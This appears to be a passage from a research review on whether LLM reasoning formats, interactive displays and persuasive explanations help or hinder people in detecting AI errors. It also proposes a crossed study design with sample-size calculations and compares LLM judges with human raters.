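The researchers also measured localisation, the ability to point to the faulty step. Localisation is harder to fake than detection, because someone who calls everything wrong detects every error but still has to locate each one.

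### Six formats for the same problem

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve each problem in six formats. The problems came from three benchmarks covering school mathematics, factual questions that require combining several sources, and logic puzzles. The earlier example of a coat that costs $40 after a 20% discount shows how the formats differ.

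- **Direct answer:** the prompt asks only for the answer, $50, although the outputs seem to have included some steps as well.
- **Plain step-by-step text:** the sale price is 80% of the original, so the original is $40 divided by 0.8.
- **Repeated attempts:** the model solves the problem five times and takes the most common answer.
- **Plan-then-solve:** the model first writes a plan (find what share of the price is left, then divide) and then carries it out.
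- **Least-to-most:** the model splits the problem into smaller questions (what share of the price is left? what was the full price?) and answers them in order.
- **Template:** the model looks up a general method for this type of problem and fills in the numbers.

The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats. Otherwise, a format might have looked easier to check simply because it produced more correct answers. Only 27 of the 140 problems qualified, so they may not be typical.

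The researchers then planted one error, either a miscalculation or a false premise, in each of 42 traces from nine of the 27 problems. Each of the 50 participants looked for errors in a single problem, which they saw in all six formats in random order. Only some of these versions contained an error.

Lim and colleagues do not say whether the planted errors changed the displayed final answer. Their scoring suggests that the errors did, because participants got full credit only if they said the error affected the answer. Participants said so in 148 of the 153 cases where they had picked out a step in a flawed trace. If the displayed answer was wrong, participants could have noticed that it differed from the answer in the clean versions. If it was still correct, it would have conflicted with the flawed step, which is also a clue, and anyone who missed the error would have accepted a correct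 answer, which is not over-trust. The study therefore measures how well people check reasoning, but it cannot give a false-positive rate for wrong answers.

### Few trials for each format

| Format | Chosen as most helpful, of 50 people | Errors detected | False alarms | Faulty step located | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 (6%) | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 2.9 |
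| Plain step-by-step | 11 (22%) | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2.8 |
| Repeated attempts | 0 (0%) | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 2.7 |
| Plan-then-solve | 13 (26%) | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 2.6 |
| Least-to-most | 11 (22%) | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 2.2 |
| Template | 7 (14%) | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 2.7 |

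The d′ column, calculated from the counts, measures how well participants told flawed traces from clean ones. The values are far higher than in Park and colleagues' study, where the highest for any type of flaw was about 1.5. Participants could compare six versions of the same solution, so a figure that appeared in only one would have stood out. Ordinary users see a single version and can't make that comparison. Detection was above 90% in every format, so the detection rate does not help in choosing between formats.

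The researchers emphasise that plain step-by-step text produced the fewest false alarms, but it produced only three fewer than plan-then-solve or least-to-most, which could easily be due to chance (p about 0.4 and 0.2). They also counted "I cannot determine" as reporting an error. Participants answered this way for ten flawed traces, none of them in the direct or plain format. The paper does not report how many false alarms were "I cannot determine" answers, so some may have been expressions of doubt.

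Any difference in false alarms between plain text and least-to-most could also come from the type of question. For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the least-to-most and template formats, so everyone assigned to those questions saw a clean version of the plain text. If the benchmarks had equal numbers of participants, about 17 of the 26 clean plain-text trials were factual questions. The clean least-to-most trials would have included fewer factual questions.

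The difference in localisation between plain text and plan-then-solve is harder to attribute to chance (p about 0.004), although comparing six formats makes it more likely that some pair will differ a lot by chance. The localisation percentages exclude people who did not name a step. Across all flawed traces, participants located 88% of the errors in plain text, 73% in least-to-most and 50% in plan-then-solve.

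The figure for plan-then-solve may be low partly because a mistake in a plan can appear again when the model carries the plan out, and a participant who pointed to the second occurrence would have been marked wrong. The same could happen with templates, which had the lowest localisation of all. The data came from only six flawed traces in the plain format and six in plan-then-solve, so one or two ambiguous traces could have had a large effect.

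All participants were students in courses taught by the principal investigator, and 13 of the 64 who started did not finish. Lim and colleagues also acknowledge that each format used a different prompt, so the traces could differ in length, wording and detail as well as structure.

### Preferred formats and useful formats

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but that simpler text is better for checking. The evidence for that preference is weak. Plan-then-solve received 13 votes, while plain text and least-to-most received 11 each. Plain text received the most votes on three narrower questions, including which format made errors easiest to detect (16 of 50).

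The researchers also point out that people considered least-to-most the best format for locating errors, even though it had the highest false-alarm rate. But locating errors is a different skill from avoiding false alarms, and participants did locate errors well in least-to-most, so the 13 people who chose it for this purpose made a reasonable choice. Preference and performance were more clearly mismatched for plan-then-solve, which was the most popular format overall but had one of the lowest localisation rates.

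The trust ratings provide little further evidence against structured formats. Participants said they would rely most on plain text, which they rated 4.04 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.88 for plan-then-solve and 3.52 for least-to-most. They were slightly less inclined to verify plan-then-solve than plain text, but the difference was 0.2 points on another five-point scale, and individual ratings varied by far more.

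The exam-problem and meal experiments described earlier are better evidence that people's preferences can be a poor guide, because the texts and designs they rated highest were not the ones that helped them most.

### Making the same steps easier to follow

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of displaying the same reasoning on screen. The study analysed data from 125 undergraduates at two American universities, each randomly assigned to one display. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, generated the displays from solutions to problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics questions.

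The standard display was ordinary text. Interactive text split the solution into steps that the user could move through with buttons. The program-like display showed each step as a line of simplified code, with the current values of the variables. The graph showed quantities and results as boxes connected by lines. All three interactive displays put a summary of the problem beside the reasoning and gave each quantity its own colour.

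Each student judged ten solutions with no time limit. One was correct, and the other nine each contained a different type of error, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a wrong unit conversion. If students thought a solution was incorrect, they had to identify the faulty step.

| Display | Judgments that were right | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
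| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Program-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The first column, labeled error detection in the abstract, also includes judgments of the one correct solution. Because nine in ten solutions were wrong, a student who always answered "wrong" would have scored 90%, above every group's average. A display that simply made students more suspicious would therefore have raised their scores.

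Suspicion cannot explain the gains in localisation, though. Each solution had four to seven steps, so a guess would find the faulty one 14% to 25% of the time. If the graph had only led students to reject 12% more of the solutions, and they had guessed at the error in each, they would have identified about 2 to 3 points more of the faulty steps. The actual increase was 19 points, which is fairly good evidence that the graph helped students find mistakes.

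It is less clear which feature helped. The three interactive displays did not differ significantly from one another, so the colours, summary and layout they shared may have mattered more than the graph. No two displays differed significantly in time either. The paper also reports the same overall test result for accuracy, localisation and time (H = 13.12, p = 0.004), which is almost certainly a mistake for at least two of them. Separate comparisons with standard text still support the improvements in accuracy and localisation.

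Zhou and colleagues found no general conflict between what students liked and what helped them. The graph had the best results and the highest satisfaction ratings, while standard text had the lowest ratings and the worst results. However, each student used only one display, so the ratings do not show which one students would have chosen after trying all four.

These results are compatible with Lim and colleagues' finding that plain text had an advantage. Plan-then-solve and template formats add material to read, while the interactive displays rearrange existing steps so that each is easier to compare with the problem. But undergraduates could solve these school problems themselves, and a clearer layout may help less when someone doesn't know whether a step is valid.

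### What a step depended on

Checking an argument usually means asking what each step is based on. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a reasoning trace influenced a later one. It used traces that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, wrote while correctly solving GSM8K problems.

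To find which earlier sentences influenced a later one, the researchers deleted the earlier sentences one at a time and had the model write the later sentence again from the remaining text. They turned off random variation in the model's output, so any change had to come from the deletion. If another language model judged that the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, the researchers counted the later sentence as dependent on the deleted one.

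The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 questions each. For every question, they chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced a marked sentence. As a hint, they also saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote after the deletion. They were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Taking longer did not help, nor did a background in science or experience with AI.

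Participants were not much more reliable when they agreed. On half of the questions, at least 50% of them chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only about 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%). Accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's. The Qwen3 figure is worse than chance, which suggests that participants' expectations led them to the wrong sentences.

In one problem, glasses cost $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that price. DeepSeek-R1 works out that 16 glasses cost $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" This question depended on the trace's opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model would have gone on to state the total cost. Most participants thought the question depended on the sentence calculating the discounted price.

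Readers could not be expected to work this out from the meaning of the sentences, because the test measures which words affected what the model wrote next, and these can differ from the statements that support a conclusion. A person who chose the discount calculation may have understood the argument. The result therefore shows that people cannot reliably tell from the text what influenced the model, even when they can follow the mathematics. It does not show that they are bad at finding invalid steps.

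Someone overseeing an AI system may want to know whether the model relied on a doubtful statement in its reasoning trace, and the apparent logic of the text does not reliably show this. Participants in Lim and colleagues' study almost always said that an error affected the final answer. But if an error was planted in a trace after the model had finished, it cannot have influenced the model.

### When checking is worth the effort

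In an older account of over-reliance, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people decide whether to check an AI's suggestion by weighing the effort against what they could gain. An explanation should reduce over-reliance if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task alone. When the two take about the same effort, people may accept the suggestion without checking.

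The researchers tested this with 731 people in five studies involving mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. In the explanation condition, it also highlighted a path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, highlighted paths made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, the paths led people to accept wrong suggestions less often. Finding the exit in a maze this large takes a long time, but checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is fairly quick.

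When the same path was written out as directions ("left, up, right"), people had to trace the words onto the maze, and they accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who had no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the researchers instead turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people in this group accepted a wrong suggestion. But the researchers already knew where the mistake was, which a working system would not. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool for finding errors in reasoning traces automatically, designed after a survey of nine experienced users. If such a tool missed an error, the rest of the trace could seem safer than it was.

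Rewards mattered too. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the trade-off in words, but a simple formula captures much of it. Checking is worthwhile if:

(1 − p) × s × B > C

Here p is the chance that the AI is right, s is the chance that checking a wrong answer leads to the right one, B is the value of getting the answer right and C is the cost of checking. If the AI is wrong one time in five and checking always works, checking is worth 10 cents on average with a 50-cent reward and 0.2 cents with a one-cent reward. If the AI is wrong one time in twenty, checking is worth 2.5 cents with the 50-cent reward. People might therefore accept a larger share of a reliable system's errors without being careless. The maze experiments kept the AI's accuracy roughly constant,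 so they did not test this.

The interactive displays partly fit the account, since students found more errors when the same steps were easier to compare with the problem. But the researchers had asked them to look for errors, and nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so the students had little reason to accept answers without checking. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether people can find errors than of whether they choose to look for them.

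In Lim and colleagues' study, how easy a format was to understand only partly matched how many errors participants located in it. Participants rated plain text the easiest to understand (4.12 out of 5) and located the most errors in it. However, they rated least-to-most the second hardest (3.28) and still located 73% of its errors, more than in any other format except plain text. Least-to-most is apparently hard to understand but easy to check, perhaps because each small question has its own answer.

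In Levy and colleagues' experiment, people earned bonuses for high scores and spent about 52 seconds on each question, but did little better than guessing. In the formula, s was close to zero because the text did not contain the information they needed. Making checking easier helps only if the check can reveal the mistake. In the mazes, a check could always reveal it, because every wrong path crossed a wall. A persuasive wrong explanation may have no such visible fault. However clear the argument was, Wen and colleagues' raters could expose an invented quotation only by searching the passage.

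Ready access to evidence can make that kind of check easier, which may be why Warren and colleagues' participants consulted their documents far more often than Kim and colleagues' participants followed links. But neither experiment measured the effort of checking separately. Without such a measure, the account is hard to disprove for written explanations, because a researcher can always say afterwards that an unhelpful explanation took too much effort to check.

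## How to design a study that detects over-trust

A researcher testing whether persuasive explanations make people accept wrong answers has to decide what participants see, how much they could work out alone and how they respond. The experiments described so far differ on all three points, so their results are hard to compare. In the table, errors are "natural" if the model made them on its own, "assigned" if researchers told a model to defend a wrong answer, and "planted" if researchers altered the reasoning or simulated the AI.

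| Study | Task | Could raters check? | AI right | Final answer shown | Errors | Main measure | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Reading questions; programs | Partly, within 3 or 10 minutes | About half (reading) | Yes | Natural | Accept or reject | 35; 10 |
| Kim and colleagues | Factual questions | Only through links | 50% | Yes | Assigned | Agreement | 308 |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Exam and trivia questions | Rarely | 50% (PaLM 2), 63% (small GPT-4o) | Yes | Natural | Estimated chance of being right | 122; 179 |
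| Danry and colleagues | News headlines | From memory | About half | Yes | Assigned | Belief, 1–5 | 589 |
| Park and colleagues | Moral verdicts | Yes | About half | Yes | Planted | Error reports, agreement, trust | 800 |
| Palod and colleagues | Hard exam problems | Rarely | 50% | Yes | Natural | Accept or reject | 125 |
| Si and colleagues | Factual claims | With passages | 78% | Not in two-sided texts | Natural | Own verdict | 80 |
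| Fernandes and colleagues | Law-school admission problems | By solving them | 50% | At once or behind a button | Natural | Own answers, estimated score | 559 |
| Lim and colleagues | Mathematics, facts, logic | Yes | 100% before planting | Yes | Planted | Finding the error | 50 |
| Zhou and colleagues | School mathematics | Yes | 10% | Yes | Planted | Finding the error | 125 |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Mazes | Yes, with effort | About 80% | Yes | Planted | Following wrong suggestions | 731 |

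Only two of these experiments, by Si and colleagues and by Fernandes and colleagues, withheld the answer from some participants, and both changed something else at the same time.

### Comparisons that studies leave out

A study needs a group that sees only the AI's answer so that researchers can tell how much the explanation adds to over-trust. Danry and colleagues included such a group, but Wen and colleagues did not.

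Studies also tend to collect too few judgments of wrong answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares an AI's prediction alone with predictions accompanied by a model's explanation, an expert's explanation or a list of probabilities. Each condition had 20 people who each answered ten law-school admission questions, giving at most 200 judgments, and only those about the AI's wrong answers can reveal over-trust. Studies need enough different wrong answers too, because if everyone judges the same two, recruiting more people gives a more precise result for those two but little evidence about others.

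Explanations can get better ratings without improving people's behaviour. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), 37 people shown reasoning adapted to users gave it higher usefulness ratings than 43 people gave standard reasoning (5.83 against 5.43), but they were not significantly better at judging answers or correcting mistakes. The researchers used a one-sided test for the ratings, which is more lenient than the two-sided test they used for behaviour. A two-sided test would give the difference in usefulness a p-value of about 0.09, so even the improvement in ratings is uncertain.

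A study that measures only accuracy can also miss changes in how often people follow the AI. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested three styles of explanation and a prediction with no explanation on two datasets. The style affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03) but made no significant difference to their accuracy (p = 0.44).

### One output alone or several together

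*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) found that false explanations lowered trust only when people could compare them with other explanations. The study's 99 participants imagined being reporters who used AI to write headlines. A model suggested each headline in one of 11 styles, two of which included a deliberately false explanation of the suggestion.

When participants rated the responses one at a time, the style made no significant difference to how sensible, useful or trustworthy they found them (p = 0.60 for trust). Most ratings were favourable, with an average close to 4 out of 5. When participants then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness, they placed the false explanations below ordinary justifications. The researchers conclude that people can recognise a misleading reply when they can compare it with others but are poor at catching one on its own.

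That is a reasonable warning about trust ratings, but it doesn't measure over-trust, because the headlines had no right answer and trusting one was therefore not a mistake. A ranking also forces people to put something last, even if they trust it almost as much as the rest. Participants always did the ranking after the ratings, when they had already read every response.

The study's format should match the situation the researcher is studying. Someone who asks a chatbot a question normally sees one reply, while annotators who produce training data often compare two.

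### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments that included a comparison without AI and varied time and rewards. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their pooled analysis covers 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials.

Participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. They could consult GPT-4o in a chat window, and did so about half the time. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

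When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. They overrode it and answered correctly in 19.7% of cases, and overrode it but still answered wrongly in 7.1%.

The 73.2% measures how often people agreed with the AI, not how often it misled them. In the first experiment, people without AI answered 45.8% of questions correctly, while people with access to a chatbot that was wrong answered 31.5% correctly, a drop of about 14 percentage points. If access affected only people who opened the chat (53% of these trials), it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points. That is a large effect, but much smaller than the 80% rate at which people followed wrong answers in this experiment, because many of them would have made the same tempting mistake without help.

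The chatbot always gave an explanation with its answer, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer. They do show that a study needs a group without AI to distinguish people the chatbot influenced from people who would have given the same answer anyway.

The third experiment had 450 participants. For each correct answer, some of them earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery. They also learned after every question whether they had been right.

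| When people consulted the AI | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| d′, calculated from these rates | 0.31 | 1.22 |

In the pooled analysis, surrender fell to 57.9% with rewards and feedback. People followed more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice, so they became better at telling the two apart. But they also got better at the questions themselves: on a question without AI, 64.2% answered correctly, compared with 42.4% of those without rewards or feedback. They could solve these puzzles by thinking harder, which people judging an exam problem beyond their ability could not do.

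The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the feedback. A reward gives people a reason to check, and people can learn from feedback that the AI has been misleading them. A study of ordinary over-trust should pay participants for correct judgments but give no feedback until the end, because users rarely find out immediately that an answer was wrong.

### Time limits and raters' ability

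A time limit can leave people unable to check the advice, in which case the study measures how they guess. It can also make slow typing look like poor judgment. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, half of the participants had 30 seconds per question, and the researchers counted missing answers as wrong. These participants followed correct advice 67.4% of the time, compared with 80.3% for those without a limit, but the two groups followed wrong advice about equally often (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without).

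Shaw and Nave conclude from a pooled analysis that time pressure increased surrender to wrong advice (p = 0.044). The analysis compares how often people followed wrong advice with how often they successfully overrode it, and successful overrides became rare under the time limit. Someone who distrusted the advice but ran out of time would not count as having successfully overridden it. A safer design sets no time limit and records how long people take. If the study is meant to test the effect of time pressure, it can randomly assign different limits.

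Raters who can solve the problem themselves may ignore the explanation, which can hide an effect of its style. To identify such raters, Palod and colleagues asked anyone who claimed to know a solution to enter it before seeing the AI's. A group that answers the questions without any AI output gives a better check on ability, because it doesn't depend on raters' judgments of their own ability.

### A crossed design

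To separate the effects of style and of the visible answer, researchers can randomly assign people to six groups.

| | Final answer shown | Final answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Answer only | Question only |
| Plain explanation | Answer and plain explanation | Plain explanation alone |
| Polished explanation | Answer and polished explanation | Polished explanation alone |

Each participant judges the model's answers to eight problems, four right and four wrong, without knowing the proportion. The problems come from a pool of perhaps 80, so that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual ones. The wrong answers should be the model's natural errors, because planted errors may be easier or harder to notice.

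The plain and polished explanations must make the same claims in the same order and be about the same length. If the polished version gives an extra reason, the study no longer tests style alone. In the earlier coat example, where the AI wrongly answers $48, a plain version might read: "20% of $40 is $8. The discount took off $8. Put the $8 back." A polished version might read: "Since 20% of $40 is $8, restoring that $8 simply reverses the discount." People who don't know the study's purpose should list the claims in each version, and the researchers should rewrite any pair whose lists differ.

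This requirement rules out directly comparing a full reasoning trace with its summary, because a summary leaves things out. Researchers could instead remove one feature of the trace at a time, such as its restarts or its expressions of doubt, and replace it with neutral text of the same length.

Each effect then has its own comparison.

| Compare this group | With this group | To measure the effect of |
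|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Question only | Seeing a bare answer |
| Answer and plain explanation | Answer only | Adding an explanation |
| Answer and polished explanation | Answer and plain explanation | Polish, with the answer visible |
| Polished explanation alone | Plain explanation alone | Polish, with the answer hidden |
| Answer and plain explanation | Plain explanation alone | Showing the answer beside an explanation |

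For each comparison, the researchers calculate how much the false-positive rate and hit rate change, then use these rates to calculate the changes in sensitivity and response bias. To test whether polish misleads people more when the answer is visible, they subtract the effect of polish with the answer hidden from its effect with the answer visible.

Making half of the answers wrong is efficient but may make people unusually suspicious. A version with a more reliable AI would test this, but people would have to judge more answers. To see four wrong ones, they would have to judge 20 answers if the AI is right 80% of the time, and 80 if it is right 95% of the time.

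### Asking for a judgment when there is no answer

All six groups need a question that works whether or not the display includes a final answer. One solution is to give participants two options and ask which is right and how sure they are. For the coat, the options would be $48 and $50. One option is always the AI's answer, and the other is the correct answer if the AI is wrong or a tempting wrong answer if the AI is right. In the groups that see the final answer, the display also shows which option the AI chose.

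Choosing the AI's option counts as a hit if the AI was right and as a false positive if it was wrong. People in the question-only group will sometimes choose the same option by coincidence, and how often they do is the baseline for the other groups. A "can't tell" button separates people who are unsure from those who accept the AI's answer.

Listing the options makes the task easier than judging a single answer, because a person can take 20% off each of $48 and $50 and see which gives $40. Researchers could check how much this matters by asking some of the people who see the AI's answer to accept or reject it instead of choosing from a list.

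In *Graphionale* (2026), a study of written and graphical explanations, people instead answered each question first, read a model's rationale that did not recommend an answer, and could then revise their own. Five of the 15 rationales came from wrong answers. Comparing the two answers shows who changed their mind, but making people commit first may affect how they use the rationale. The question-only group in the six-group design provides a baseline without that side effect.

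Researchers also need to know whether each explanation reveals the answer. Before the main study, they can ask separate readers which option each explanation supports. If almost everyone can tell, as with "put the $8 back", the hidden-answer groups test only whether stating the answer explicitly matters. The study needs enough problems whose explanations don't reveal the answer.

### How many people are needed

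Suppose people accept 50% of wrong answers with a plain explanation, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60% with a polished one. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

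Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false-positive rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 judgments of wrong answers per group.

Four judgments by one person give less information than four by different people, because some people are more trusting than others. If each person makes m judgments and any two of them have correlation r, the required number of judgments rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. With four wrong answers per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.3. Each group then needs about 500 judgments, or 125 people, and all six groups together need 750 people. If the correlation is 0.3, each group needs about 183 people.

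Palod and colleagues had 25 people per group. With a correlation of 0.1, a study of that size has only about a 24% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, and would reliably detect only differences of more than 20 percentage points.

Detecting an interaction takes more participants because the estimate combines the uncertainty of four rates instead of two, and because interactions are often smaller than the effects they compare. The next table uses the same assumptions, with a false-positive rate of 50% for plain explanations in both displays.

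| What the study should detect | Judgments of wrong answers per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Polish adds 10 points in one display | 385 | 125 |
| Polish adds 10 points with the answer visible and none with it hidden | About 780 | About 250 |
| Polish adds 10 points with the answer visible and 5 with it hidden | About 3,100 | About 1,000 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, and it requires about 4,000 people in the four groups with explanations. A study of 750 people that found no significant interaction would therefore be weak evidence that the display makes no difference.

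An explanation changes sensitivity if it raises acceptance of wrong answers by more or less than acceptance of correct ones. This is an interaction between the explanation and the answer's correctness, which helps explain why so many experiments find a shift towards acceptance but leave the effect on sensitivity unclear.

The study would need fewer participants if each person saw both styles. With two wrong answers in each style, a study of about 175 people could detect the 10-point effect of polish, instead of 250 in two separate groups. But people who see both styles can compare them, which may exaggerate the difference, as the rankings of headlines suggest.

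These numbers also depend on people judging many different problems. A polished explanation may help people with one problem and mislead them on another, so the analysis has to allow for differences between problems as well as between people.

### Models in place of human raters

A language model can judge thousands of answers in an afternoon, which would solve the problem of sample size. Two 2026 studies tested how explanations affect these judges, and both found shifts similar to those in people.

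Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge candidate answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. They changed only the explanation that came with each answer. With a plain justification, the judges accepted 70% of the wrong answers on average, up from 58% without one. They also accepted more of the correct answers (87%, up from 77%). The average response bias moved clearly towards acceptance, while sensitivity hardly changed. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

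Explanations written with 41 persuasion techniques misled the judges about as much as plain justifications did. The explanations misled judges even on easy questions, 93% of which the judges could answer correctly themselves. Telling judges to be conservative, or to solve the question first, led them to reject more wrong answers on average, but the benefit varied from model to model.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compares LLM judgments of answers shown with and without the reasoning that produced them. It reports that the reasoning misled weak judges, while strong judges used it more selectively. The paper's error figures are shares of all answers, although it defines one of them as a share of wrong answers. The next table converts these figures to hit and false-positive rates for 500 factual questions. The answering model,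 Qwen3-8B, got 23% of the questions right.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts became more accurate with reasoning (84%, up from 76%), but mainly because it rejected more answers and most of the answers were wrong. None of the four judges got better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Every judge accepted more answers when the reasoning was more convincing, written by DeepSeek-V3.1.

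The judges also reacted to irrelevant text. When Tu and colleagues added true statements unrelated to the question, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, to the start of the reasoning, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, even though the answers were the same. Human readers might also find such statements suspicious, but nobody has shown that they would react as strongly.

Neither study compared the model judges' verdicts with people's verdicts on the same answers, and the judges differed greatly from one another. With a plain justification, InternVL3.5-8B's rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 42% to 10%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28% to 39%. A researcher who replaced people with one model could therefore find that justifications make judges much worse at rejecting wrong answers, or better at it, depending on the model. Running the same model thousands of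 times would make the result more precise but no more representative of people.

Models are more useful for preparing a human study, where they can help identify explanations that reveal the answer or pairs that differ in content. Cai and colleagues also used two controls that would work with human raters. One was generic text that looked like an explanation but contained nothing about the question, and the other was an explanation taken from a different question. The generic text made the judges slightly less willing to accept answers, and the mismatched explanations made them much less willing, so extra text alone did not cause the shift towards acceptance. A human study could add a seventh group that sees the generic text beside the final answer, to test whether the mere presence of an explanation reassures people.
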